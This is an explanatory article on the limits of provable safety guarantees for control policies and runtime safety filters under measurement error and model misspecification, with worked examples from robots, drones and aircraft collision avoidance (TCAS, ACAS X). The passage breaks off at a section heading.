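# Can control policies for AI systems carry provable safety guarantees when measurements are noisy and models are wrong?

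## What a safety guarantee for a control policy says

A control policy is a rule that chooses an action from the measurements available at the time. Thermostats and autopilots use control policies, and engineers now also use them to limit what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do. For example, a policy might block a risky command that a language model has proposed, or brake a robot when a person steps close. For some policies, engineers have proved that the system stays safe. Such a proven statement is called a safety guarantee, and it depends on assumptions, usually about how large measurement errors can be and how the system behaves. Real sensors are noisy and real systems rarely match their models exactly, so much of a guarantee's value depends on what happens when an assumption is wrong.

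A water heater illustrates the parts of a safety guarantee. Suppose a cutout switches off the heating element when the thermometer reads 80 °C or more, and the unsafe event is water boiling at 100 °C. The thermometer is accurate to within 3 °C and takes a reading every 4 seconds. The water warms by at most 1 °C per second, and heat left in the element adds at most 5 °C after switch-off. In the worst case, the thermometer reads just under 80 °C when the water is at almost 83 °C. The water reaches almost 87 °C by the next reading, which triggers the cutout. The leftover heat then takes the water to almost 92 °C, so it never boils.

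This bit of arithmetic is a certificate, meaning a computed bound or checkable proof that supports the guarantee for one particular system. The 20 degrees between the cutout's setting and the boiling point are the margin. With the numbers taken out, the guarantee has a form that recurs almost everywhere in the field:

*If the system belongs to a stated model class, and the measurement error stays in a stated set, then under this control policy the unsafe event never occurs (or occurs with probability at most ε).*

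The model class consists of every tank that warms no faster than 1 °C per second and gains no more than 5 °C after switch-off. The error set contains all measurement errors from −3 to +3 °C. The proof covers every combination of these tanks and errors, but does not cover tanks or errors outside these limits.

### Never, rarely, or rarely on average

A guarantee that a policy is "safe" can mean different things. For example, a safety filter checks each proposed action and blocks or changes any it cannot show to be safe. If it checks 10,000 actions with ε set at 0.001, a worst-case guarantee rules out any harmful action. A probabilistic guarantee for the whole run allows up to a 0.1% chance of one or more harmful actions. A long-run-average guarantee allows ten harmful actions in every such run, plus a few more early on.

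*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear statement of the worst-case kind. Its system moves from one state to the next under a control input and a disturbance, which can take any value in a bounded set. A state counts as safe if some control policy keeps the system out of the failure set at every future time, whatever the disturbance does. The paper models this as a game in which the disturbance is chosen after the control input. It notes that the bounded set and the model together define the conditions under which the guarantee is meant to hold.

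The proofs in that paper apply to a function that solves the game exactly. For a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state dimensions, the team trained a neural network to approximate that function, so the proofs do not automatically cover the robot. It stayed safe in all 50 trials, compared with 38% of trials with an older filter and 16% with no filter. This is a good test result, but if the trials were independent, 50 successes in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

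For some systems, no controller can guarantee that the system will never leave the safe set. Many standard noise models, including the bell curve, put no upper limit on the size of a disturbance. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a system with unbounded noise will leave the safe set at some finite time with probability 1. They therefore define a controller as ε-safe over a horizon of H steps if the chance of staying safe through all of them is at least 1 − ε. If each step carries a risk of at most δ, the chance of staying safe for the whole run is at least (1 − δ)^H. This bound shrinks quickly as H grows, so a probability of safety is close to meaningless without a time span. With a risk of one in a thousand per step, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only 37%. To bring the risk over those 1,000 steps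 down to 1%, δ has to be about one in 100,000.

The same paper illustrates how the required safety margin grows when the designer knows less. If the designer knows only the mean and variance of the safety score at the next step, keeping the per-step risk to 1% requires a mean about 10 standard deviations above the required level. If the designer also knows that the score follows a bell curve, 2.3 standard deviations are enough. If even the mean is unknown and the designer has only samples, the guarantee needs a second probability, the confidence that the risk bound itself holds, because the samples may be unrepresentative.

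The meaning of a safety guarantee also depends on what its probability averages over. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) gives a medical example in which a policy is safe on average across patients but unsafe when it recommends surgery. If, for instance, 2% of patients get surgery, half of those are harmed, and no other patients are, the overall rate is 1%, and a guarantee of "at most 1%" holds. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own guarantee, which averages over situations and draws of the calibration data. That guarantee also requires the mix of situations to stay stable.

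Long-run-average guarantees drop nearly all assumptions about the data, which sounds almost too good. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a single dial λ for how boldly the system acts. After each step the dial moves according to the loss ℓ (between 0 and 1) that the step produced:

λ(next) = λ(now) + η · (ε − ℓ)

Here ε is the target for the average loss and η sets how fast the dial moves. A bad step makes the system more cautious, and good steps slowly make it less so. Summing the rule over t steps gives an average loss of exactly ε + (λ(first) − λ(last)) / (ηt). As long as the dial cannot fall without limit, any excess over ε shrinks toward zero as t grows, so the average settles at ε or below. This holds for any sequence of events, even one an adversary picks. The only substantial condition is that the system has a safe fallback, meaning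 that once the dial is low enough, losses must come down within a fixed number of steps.

In the paper's own experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a scene of recorded pedestrians while keeping, on average, at least 2 metres from the nearest one. At the slowest dial speed it averaged 3.3 metres, well within the target, but still collided with someone. At the three faster speeds it crossed without a collision in 16 to 17 seconds. A fully cautious robot avoided collisions but never got across. The experiment used one scene and one starting point, so the particular speeds mean little, but the collision shows that "provably low average risk" does not mean "no accidents". A bound on how often violations happen also doesn't limit how severe they are, which is why *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) tracks the average cost of violations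 as well as their frequency.

### How a measurement can be wrong

Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true one. It comes in three main forms, and a proof that accounts for one may not account for another.

Noise is error that varies randomly from one reading to the next, as when a heater's thermometer jumps about by a degree though the temperature hasn't changed. Averaging reduces noise, and the average of four independent readings has half the spread of a single reading. Bias pushes every reading the same way, so averaging doesn't remove it. Limescale on the probe might make it read 15 °C low, and the average of a thousand readings would still be 15 °C low. Delay means that a reading reflects an earlier value. If a probe takes 10 seconds to respond and the water warms by 1 °C per second, the reading is 10 °C behind, though the same probe would be accurate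 in water at a steady temperature.

Worst-case proofs need only a limit on the total error from noise, bias and delay. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) is a typical example. Its controller has only an estimate of the state, and the proof requires the true state to stay within a fixed distance of that estimate at all times. At the start, every state within that distance of the estimate must already be in the safe set.

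Probabilistic proofs can use a smaller allowance, but they require stronger assumptions. *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (2026) contains a certificate that tolerates extra noise in the data if the errors are bounded, independent of one another and zero on average. The last condition rules out bias. The paper also warns that the conditions may no longer hold if an engineer tunes the controller on the same noisy data that the certificate uses, because the tuning depends on the particular errors in those data.

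### How a model can be wrong

Some model errors are just wrong parameter values. If the water warms at 1.5 °C per second but the proof uses 1 °C per second, someone can measure the rate and redo the calculation. Model misspecification is harder to fix because no choice of parameter values makes the model match the real system.

One way a model can be wrong is by leaving out a mechanism. Suppose the tank also takes hot water from a rooftop solar panel that the cutout does not control. The proof then fails whatever value it uses for the element's leftover heat, because the panel keeps adding heat for as long as the sun shines. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy.

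Another form of model error is a disturbance outside the set that the proof allows for, such as a gust stronger than any the designer considered. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) shows that a learning system stays safe even with a wrong model, provided that the model is pessimistic, meaning that its worst-case prediction is at least as bad as what really happens. For example, a proof that assumes a heater warms its tank by 2 °C per second still protects most tanks, because they warm more slowly than that.

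Another problem is distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which someone collected the data and those in which the system runs. This shift is harder to handle when the control policy itself causes it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) gives an example with one variable x and one control u. The model assumes that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the sign of the control's effect wrong whenever x is above −1. Engineers collect data under a fixed policy that always applies the same negative control, and every run is safe. From those runs they compute how large the model's error tends to be and build a safety filter with that much margin. The new filter picks different actions, the model's error under those actions is different, and the system leaves the safe set. More data from the old policy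 would not help, because using the margin computed from those data changes the policy, which changes the errors the margin has to cover.

### What the assumptions do to the bound

All of this can be put into one inequality. Let A stand for "every assumption in the proof holds". The chance of harm splits into two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) · P(A) + P(harm | not A) · P(not A)

The guarantee covers the first part, where P(harm | A) is at most ε. It gives no information about P(harm | not A), which could be as high as 1. Since P(A) is also at most 1,

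**P(harm) ≤ ε + P(assumptions fail)**

If ε is one in a million and the chance that some assumption fails is 1%, the bound is 1.0001%. A better proof that reduced ε to one in a billion would still leave the bound at about 1%. For a worst-case guarantee, ε is zero, so the bound is just the chance that an assumption fails. Both terms must refer to the same period, since a sensor with a 1% chance of drifting this month has a larger chance of drifting over a year.

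This argument comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010), which applies it to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. In its example, a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe given a flaw, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. The example also shows that ε + P(assumptions fail) is an upper bound that may be far above the actual risk. For instance, most heaters with scaled-up thermometers do not boil. Claiming a lower figure requires a separate argument, because the proof does not establish one.

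Nobody has good numbers on how often assumptions fail, though Ord and colleagues collect some hints. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received the scrutiny of the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven used a chain of about 30 steps to put the probability of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument. The collider had run for five years before two researchers found a gap in the reasoning. When they repaired it, the new risk estimate was even lower.

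Software with machine-checked proofs offers evidence closer to control policies. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. They traced the bugs to broken assumptions where proved code met the specification, the supporting tools or unproved code. They found no bugs in the proved protocols after more than eight months that included a deliberate search for them. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports the same pattern for a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. The verified parts have no known problems, but a number have been found in the specification and in the parts that users must take on trust. These findings suggest looking for faults mostly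 outside the proof, though the 16 bugs can't be converted into a probability of failure per year.

P(assumptions fail) is never zero, so no single proof removes all doubt. Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces it. If two safeguards each have a 1% chance of resting on a false assumption, and the failures are independent, the chance that both do is 0.01%. Two cutouts wired to the same scaled-up thermometer are not independent, because the thermometer's error affects both.

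Another remedy is to include some of the uncertainty in the bound. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) want to prove that a robot's or car's failure rate is below a threshold. For aircraft, they cite a figure of one in a billion per flight hour. They start with the failure rate in simulation and add three error terms: one for the limited number of simulated runs, one for the gap between the simulated machine and the real one, and one for the gap between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. If the sum is below the threshold, so is the true failure rate. The last two terms account for model misspecification, but someone has to determine their values, and He and colleagues list both gaps among the unsolved problems.

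The simplest remedy is to assume less. To allow for a thermometer that reads 15 °C low, we can lower the heater's cutout from 80 to 75 °C, so the water reaches 99 °C in the worst case. However, the cutout will then also act many times when the water was in no danger of boiling.

### Where to put the threshold

A control policy can raise a false alarm by intervening when there is no danger, or miss a risk by failing to intervene when there is. When measurements are noisy, intervening more readily reduces missed risks but increases false alarms.

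Suppose a monitor gives every situation a score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 in safe situations and 2 in dangerous ones. The policy raises an alarm when the score is above some threshold. At a threshold of 1, halfway between the means, 15.9% of safe situations set off an alarm and 15.9% of dangerous ones do not. A more cautious threshold of 0 reduces missed alarms to 2.3% of dangerous situations but raises false alarms to 50% of safe ones.

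The cautious setting raises false alarms in half of all safe situations, which is a worse problem when danger is rare. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 situations contain 100 dangerous ones. The cautious setting catches about 98 of them but also raises about 49,950 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 500 is real, and a person who has to check each one will probably not stay attentive for long.

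| Threshold | Standard deviation | False alarms | Missed risks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | about 1 in 190 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 50% | about 1 in 46 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% | about 1 in 24 |

The first three rows show the same monitor at different thresholds. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, and no alarm rule based on this score alone can bring their sum below 31.7%. The designer's choice of which error to limit first is partly a decision about who carries the burden of proof. Halving the noise, as in the last row, cuts both error rates to 2.3%, which no threshold could achieve with the original noise. Even then, 23 of every 24 alarms are false because danger is so rare.

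If noise were the only problem, averaging four independent readings instead of using one would achieve that halving. But if the monitor also reads 1 point too low, dangerous situations score 1 on average, exactly at the threshold, and the policy misses half of them however many readings it averages. False alarms also become rarer, so an operator who judges the monitor by its false alarms will think it has improved.

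## Safety filters for robots with bounded sensor error

A robot receives a new speed and direction many times a second. Many safety filters change each command only as much as safety requires, because halting the robot at every hint of danger would make it useless. These filters often use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach danger. The basic safety proof assumes that the filter has the robot's exact state, which is the set of numbers, such as position and speed, that determine how it can move next. Later proofs allow for errors in the measured state, each under its own assumptions.

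### How a control barrier function works

The designer first picks a function h of the state that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can simply be the distance to the wall. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ · h

Here γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With γ at 1 per second, a robot 3 m from the wall may approach at up to 3 m/s, and a robot 1 cm away at up to 1 cm/s. At the wall, h is zero, so it may not decrease.

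To see why the robot never leaves the safe set, move everything to one side: the rate of change of h, plus γh, is never negative. Multiplying that sum by e^(γt), which is always positive, gives exactly the rate of change of h · e^(γt). That product therefore never falls, which means that

h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−γt)

If h starts above zero, it stays above zero. The robot gets closer and closer to the wall but never reaches it.

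The function h is called a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one command satisfies the condition. Distance works for a robot that can change speed instantly. A heavy robot that moves at speed v and can brake at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so its designer could use h = distance − v²/(2a). Full braking keeps this h constant, so it always satisfies the condition. For example, a robot moving at 2 m/s, with brakes that reduce its speed by 2 m/s every second, needs 1 m to stop. If the wall is 1.5 m away, h is 0.5 m.

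While the robot runs, another controller proposes commands. The filter passes any command that satisfies the condition and replaces any other with the closest one that does. For many robot models the condition is linear in the command, so the filter can compute the replacement fast enough to run at every step.

### A margin for measurement error

A real filter has to calculate h from measurements. If a sensor overstates the distance to the wall, the filter lets the robot move too fast. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) extended the proof to estimates whose error has a known upper limit.

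For the wall robot the extension is simple. If the sensor is never wrong by more than m, the true distance is at least the measured distance minus m, and the robot can use that lower figure:

speed = γ · (measured distance − m)

Suppose γ is 1 per second and m is 0.2 m. The robot settles where the measured distance is 0.2 m. With an accurate sensor, it stops 0.2 m short of the wall. It stops 0.4 m short if the sensor understates the distance by 0.2 m, and right at the wall if the sensor overstates it by 0.2 m, which is the worst case the proof allows.

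Suppose the sensor overstates the distance by 0.5 m, which breaks the assumption. The robot's stopping point is then 0.3 m past the wall, so the robot hits the wall at 0.3 m/s and keeps pushing. Raising m to 0.5 m would prevent this, but a robot with an accurate sensor would then stop half a metre short, and one whose sensor understated the distance by 0.5 m would stop a full metre short. A robot that stopped that far away could not plug itself into a socket on the wall.

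For other robots, the estimate can be wrong about more than distance, so the margin has more terms. The condition that Dean and colleagues use has this form:

rate of change of h at the estimated state ≥ −γ · h(estimated state) + m · (A + B · |u|)

Here |u| is the size of the command. A limits how much the part of the condition without the command can change per unit of error in the state, and B does the same for the effect of the command. The difference between the estimated and true states can therefore worsen the condition by at most m · (A + B · |u|), so the filter adds a safety margin of exactly that size. For the wall robot, A equals γ and B is zero, which gives the speed rule above.

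The B term means that large commands need a larger reserve, because their effects are less certain. If m is too large, there may be no command that meets the condition. The paper proves that one exists wherever m is small enough compared with the command's influence on h, or with the reserve the robot would have with no command. Engineers often let the software break the condition at a penalty so that it always returns a command, but the guarantee then no longer strictly holds.

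The proof still needs a value for m. Dean and colleagues consider a camera whose images a learned model converts into positions, and they bound the model's error by the density of its training data:

error ≤ L · r + σ / √n

Here n is the number of training examples within a distance r of the current state, L reflects how quickly the right answer changes between nearby states, and σ reflects the noise in the training labels. Suppose L · r is 0.1 and σ is 1. With 100 nearby examples the bound is 0.2, and with 400 it is 0.15. More data can't bring it below 0.1 unless r shrinks, and a smaller r leaves fewer examples nearby. States where the filter can tolerate little error need more examples, so the formula also helps in deciding where to collect data.

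This bound is weaker than the safety proof requires. The paper derives it for a simple method that averages nearby examples, where it holds with high probability at any one fixed reading. According to the paper, extending it to every reading at once is not trivial.

The filter was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The safe set limited how far and how fast the vehicle could tilt. In the first test, the sensor misstated the tilt by a constant 0.2, and the filter had a margin for errors up to 0.2. The vehicle stayed in the safe set with this filter, but left it when started from the same point with a standard filter that had no margin.

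In the second test, a model trained on 800 images estimated position and tilt from a simulated camera. Again, only the filter with the margin kept the vehicle safe. But the largest error in that run was 0.201, above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the proof did not strictly cover the run. The team also estimated A and B from the steepest slopes between points on a grid, which can miss steeper slopes between those points. Each comparison used a single starting point, so the tests illustrate the method but do not measure how often it fails.

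### When readings arrive late

This proof assumes that the error depends only on the robot's current state, so it doesn't cover delayed readings, which also depend on where the robot was earlier. For example, if the wall robot has m = 0 and a perfectly accurate sensor, but each reading arrives τ seconds late, its speed is γ times its distance from the wall τ seconds ago.

Without delay, the distance shrinks like e^(−γt) and never reaches zero. With delay, we can look for a similar solution, e^(−kt), with some other rate k. Substituting it into the speed rule gives

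k · e^(−kτ) = γ

The left side is largest when k = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ), with e ≈ 2.718. If γ is larger than that, no value of k works, and a standard result on delay equations says that the distance must then swing back and forth through zero. The robot therefore crosses the line that the proof says it never crosses whenever

**γ · τ > 1/e ≈ 0.37**

With γ at 1 per second, the delay limit is about 0.37 seconds. With a shorter delay, a robot that starts from rest never reaches the wall. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, a robot that starts 3 m away hits the wall after about 1.4 seconds, at 0.6 m/s.

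The model is misspecified because it omits the delay, and no value of γ can make it predict a crash. An engineer who fitted γ to recorded approaches would still conclude that the robot never touches the wall. Tests at a delay of 0.3 seconds would seem to confirm this, but the robot could still crash if a slower camera or a software update pushed the delay over the limit.

A margin meant for sensor error can also prevent some crashes caused by delay. At 3 m/s, a reading that is 0.5 seconds old overstates the distance by 1.5 m, far more than a margin of 0.2 m allows for. But the robot slows down as it approaches, so the error shrinks, and with that margin a robot that starts 3 m away stays about 9 cm clear of the wall. If it starts more than about 5.1 m away, it still crashes. Halving γ is more dependable. It doubles the tolerable delay to 0.74 seconds, but the robot then takes twice as long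 to approach.

### What newer filters assume

Several papers from 2026 replace the fixed error bound or the fixed model with something more flexible. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) deals with models that become wrong during operation, for example when the wind turns or a drone picks up a load. Its filter holds a bank of candidate models and, at each step, scores them by how well they predicted the last few movements. It keeps the models whose scores are within a chosen tolerance of the best, then looks for a command that satisfies the barrier condition under every model it kept.

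The proof requires the bank to contain a sufficiently cautious model, though not necessarily the true one. For every command, the cautious model's value for the barrier condition must be no better than the true value. The tolerance must be wide enough to keep that model, and some command must satisfy all the conditions. A change in the dynamics must not by itself break an intermediate safety condition. The filter treats the measured state as the true state, so meeting these requirements does not protect against a bad sensor.

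In simulation, a drone carrying an unknown load had to pass through five gates while the wind reversed three times. With 11,341 models in the bank, the filter brought the drone safely to the goal from all 26 random starting points. Three filters that adapted a single estimate succeeded in 62%, 62% and 88% of runs. A filter built for the worst wind and drag was safe every time but never reached the goal, because it flew the drone out of the test area within 0.35 seconds. All the collisions under the adaptive filters happened after the software found no acceptable command and passed on the unfiltered one.

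These results are good, but they do not test the guarantee. The controller cannot determine how wide the tolerance must be, so the team chose it by trial. All the drone hardware tests used zero tolerance, which keeps only the best-fitting model, which may not be the cautious one. A wider tolerance might well have been worth using. In simulations that included altered courses, it raised the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm, and on the original course the drone still reached the goal every time. In eight real flights past an obstacle in a fan's wind, the filter with zero tolerance kept the drone in the safe set every time, while a filter with a fixed model failed in six.

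*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) describes a safety filter for robots that combine noisy readings with a motion model to estimate their state and the uncertainty of that estimate. The filter enlarges each obstacle by κ times the estimate's current standard deviation. It also plans for the estimate to jump as new readings arrive, treating each unexpected reading as a move by an opponent of limited strength. The guarantee assumes that the estimator is consistent, meaning that its stated uncertainty matches its real errors, and that those errors follow a bell curve.

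For a position in two dimensions, κ = 3 gives at least a 98.9% chance that the robot is outside the obstacle at any one instant. If the real errors are twice as large as the estimator reports, the chance that they stay within the margin falls to 67.5%. Even with a consistent estimator, the 1.1% risk applies to each instant separately, and Paudel and Borquez say that they do not prove safety over a whole run.

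Their simulations do show what the extra caution costs. In one, a car drives past an obstacle and away from the beacon that it uses to find its position, so its uncertainty grows along the way. Each filter made 2,000 runs with the same starting points and noise:

| Filter | Runs with a collision | Share of time steps in which the filter acted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 61.3% | 19% |
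| Fixed margin for typical uncertainty at the obstacle | 0.15% | 29% |
| Fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 0% | 49% |
| Margin that follows the uncertainty | 0% | 29% |

The filter with the adaptive margin was as safe as the one with the largest fixed margin and intervened much less. Its advantage over the filter with the smaller fixed margin is less clear, since the smaller-margin filter had only three collisions in 2,000 runs and changed the steering less overall.

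In a harder test, a pursuer tried to hit an evading vehicle. The new filter reduced collisions from 25–31% of runs to 0.1–2.5%, depending on the initial uncertainty, but it intervened in 91–100% of runs. The runs with and without the filter used the same starting points and noise, so these figures imply that in at least 66% of all runs, the filter intervened although the vehicle would have escaped without it. The paper attributes this to deliberately noisy sensors and to the assumption that every surprise is as harmful as possible. The filter used a neural network to approximate the unsafe region. Where the network could be checked against a more exact calculation, it wrongly marked about 4% to 8.5% of that region as safe.

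*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) describes a safety filter for a robot whose camera is under attack. The attacker can change every pixel by a small, bounded amount. A neural network estimates the robot's position from the image, and verification software calculates the full range of positions the network could have reported for any image within that bound. The filter widens this range by the network's own largest error, which engineers have to establish from trials after training. It then checks each proposed command against every position in the range. If the command could lead to danger from any of them, the filter switches to the command with the best worst-case outcome.

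The team tested this on a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway by camera. The attack drove the aircraft off the runway when the filter was off, but the filter kept it on, and 100,000 sampled paths consistent with the readings also stayed on. At one point the range of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge. The aircraft remained safe because a hard right turn was the correct response for every position near that edge. The proof depends on the same control direction being correct for all such positions, and it covers only systems with a single control input or systems that can be split into single-input parts.

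Rober and colleagues also compared their filter with the 2020 method on a simple system that had to stay between two limits. When they doubled the size of the attack, the older filter could no longer find any command that satisfied its condition. For example, suppose a drone between two walls has 0.3 m of free space in total, measures 0.15 m to each wall, and has a sensor that may be wrong by 0.2 m. With γ at 1 per second, the rule for the left wall requires the drone to move right at 0.05 m/s or more, while the rule for the right wall requires it to move left at least that fast. The newer filter's guarantee holds until the drone's possible positions include places near both walls.

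### Two states that a filter cannot tell apart

The drone could hover in still air, but in gusts it has to push away from the nearer wall, and its readings may not show which wall that is. No filter design removes this problem, because it comes from the information the filter receives.

Take one safe state and one dangerous state, and let R be the set of readings at which a filter intervenes. The false-alarm probability is the chance of a reading in R when the state is safe. The missed-risk probability is 1 minus the chance of a reading in R when the state is dangerous. Adding them gives

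false alarm + missed risk = 1 − [P(R, if dangerous) − P(R, if safe)]

The difference in brackets can never exceed the total variation distance between the two sets of readings, which is defined as the largest such difference over all possible choices of R. So for every filter,

**false alarm + missed risk ≥ 1 − total variation distance**

If the two states never produce the same reading, the distance is 1 and the lower limit on the sum of the error rates falls to zero. If they produce identical readings, the distance is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin. For the monitor in the previous section the distance was 0.683, so no threshold could bring the sum of its error rates below 31.7%.

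Taking more readings helps only with some kinds of error. Suppose the two states are positions 0.1 m apart and the sensor has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The error rates add up to at least 80% with one reading, but this lower bound falls to about 1.2% with 100 readings. If the sensor could also have a constant offset of 0.05 m in either direction, a drone 0.1 m from the wall whose sensor reads too high would get the same readings as one 0.2 m away whose sensor reads too low. The error rates for that pair add up to at least 100%, however many readings the filter averages.

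In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove essentially the same inequality for filters that approve actions. They consider an action that is acceptable in one state but not in the other. Here, the false alarm is the probability that the filter withholds that action in the first state, and the missed risk is the probability that it approves any unacceptable action in the second. These two probabilities and the total variation distance must add up to at least 1.

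Their proof is as short as the one above, but their theorem also covers filters that make test movements to learn more about the state, and it does not depend on a particular noise model. If no test movement produces different readings in the two states, the error rates still add up to at least 100%. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that control theorists already knew this for states that produce identical readings. Their contribution is to quantify the case where the readings differ a little.

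A robot with poor sensors can still be safe under the theorem. Its designers might be able to prove in advance that it never enters the dangerous state, for instance because a rail keeps it away from the wall. The filter can also restrict itself to actions that are safe in both states. The wall robot's margin does this, but it makes the robot stop up to 0.4 m short. If no such action exists, the filter can hand over to a separate recovery controller, such as one that lands the drone. That controller must also work in both states and needs its own safety proof.

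Wan and colleagues also point out that when a filter tests proposals one at a time, repeated attempts raise the chance that it approves a harmful action. If a filter wrongly approves 5% of harmful actions, its errors are independent, and a planner proposes only harmful actions until one is accepted, the chance that one gets through is 40% within 10 attempts and 92% within 50. The planner doesn't have to be malicious, since planners that retry after a rejection are common.

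A filter can compute the full set of safe actions from the measurements before looking at any proposed action. If that set contains no harmful action, repeated attempts can't get one through. A barrier filter works this way because its condition defines the whole set of allowed commands. The remaining statistical risk comes from the state estimate and is easy to underestimate. If an engineer gives each of 13 state variables its own 95% range and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 ranges contain the true values is only 51%.

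## Aircraft collision avoidance and its alert threshold

Many robot safety filters guard against every error within a bound. Collision avoidance for aircraft can't be that strict, because two airliners that will pass safely 500 feet (about 150 m) apart can look until quite late as if they will collide. A system that ordered a manoeuvre whenever a collision was possible would repeatedly disrupt busy airspace. Designers therefore weigh the probability of a collision against the harm an unnecessary order would cause.

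Large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since the 1990s. It locates nearby aircraft from their radio replies and gives two kinds of warning. A traffic alert tells the pilots to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory tells them to manoeuvre, for instance to climb, and pilots train to obey it at once. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft carries it, and by about 62 if both carry it and both crews respond.

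TCAS chooses advisories using hand-written rules that extend both flight paths in straight lines and assume that pilots react after five seconds. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew followed a controller's order to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later added a rule for that situation, but any change to such a large set of rules can affect safety and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict.

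The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore funded a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), whose decisions come from a computer optimisation. The family includes ACAS Xa for airliners, ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft and ACAS Xr for helicopters and other rotorcraft.

### How a computer builds the decision table

The optimisation starts with a list of possible states. For vertical advisories, a state consists of the altitude difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. A probabilistic model gives the chance of moving from each state to every other under each advisory. It includes random accelerations by the other aircraft (the intruder) and random delays before the pilot responds.

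The designers also assign costs. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a large cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, using a method called dynamic programming:

cost of an action now = its immediate cost + average cost of the next state, if every later choice is the best one

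Suppose, as a small example, that two aircraft fly at discrete altitude levels and collide if they are on the same level when time runs out. At each step without an advisory, the difference between their levels stays the same with probability 1/2 and goes up or down by one with probability 1/4 each. A climb advisory adds one to this change, and a descend advisory subtracts one. The penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.1 for each step with an advisory.

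One step before the end, two aircraft on the same level have a 50% chance of colliding without an advisory, for an expected cost of 0.5. A climb advisory reduces that chance to 25% and adds a cost of 0.1, so it is the better choice, with an expected cost of 0.35. If the aircraft are one level apart, the expected cost is 0.25 without an advisory and 0.1 with an advisory to move away. If they are two levels apart, the expected cost without an advisory is zero.

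The computer then uses these results to compare the choices two steps before the end. For aircraft on the same level, silence has an expected cost of ½ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.225, and a climb has an expected cost of 0.1 + ¼ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.2375. For aircraft one level apart, the expected cost is 0.1375 for silence and 0.125 for an advisory. The best policy is therefore to act at once when the aircraft are one level apart but to wait when they are on the same level, because a moment later it may be clear which way to go.

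Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same delay in a simplified version of ACAS X, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The full problem can need 10 million states. A desktop computer could solve it in about 10 minutes, and the resulting table was about 300 MB.

The system can't measure the exact state in flight, so every second it combines its sensor readings into a set of possible states, each with a probability. It looks up the cost of every advisory in each of those states, averages the costs by probability and picks the advisory with the lowest average. TCAS, by contrast, uses a single best estimate of the state. The averaging is an approximation because it treats the uncertainty as if it would disappear after the next step, and so ignores the benefit of waiting or manoeuvring to get a better reading.

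The resulting policy has the lowest average cost in the model, but this does not guarantee that aircraft never collide. The policy also depends on the model's assumptions. In one simplified version, pilots always needed exactly five seconds to respond, so the best policy gave no advisory in the last five seconds, even though a real pilot who could react in two seconds might have needed one. The designers of ACAS X therefore assigned some probability to a wide range of response delays.

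### What happens when an alert costs more

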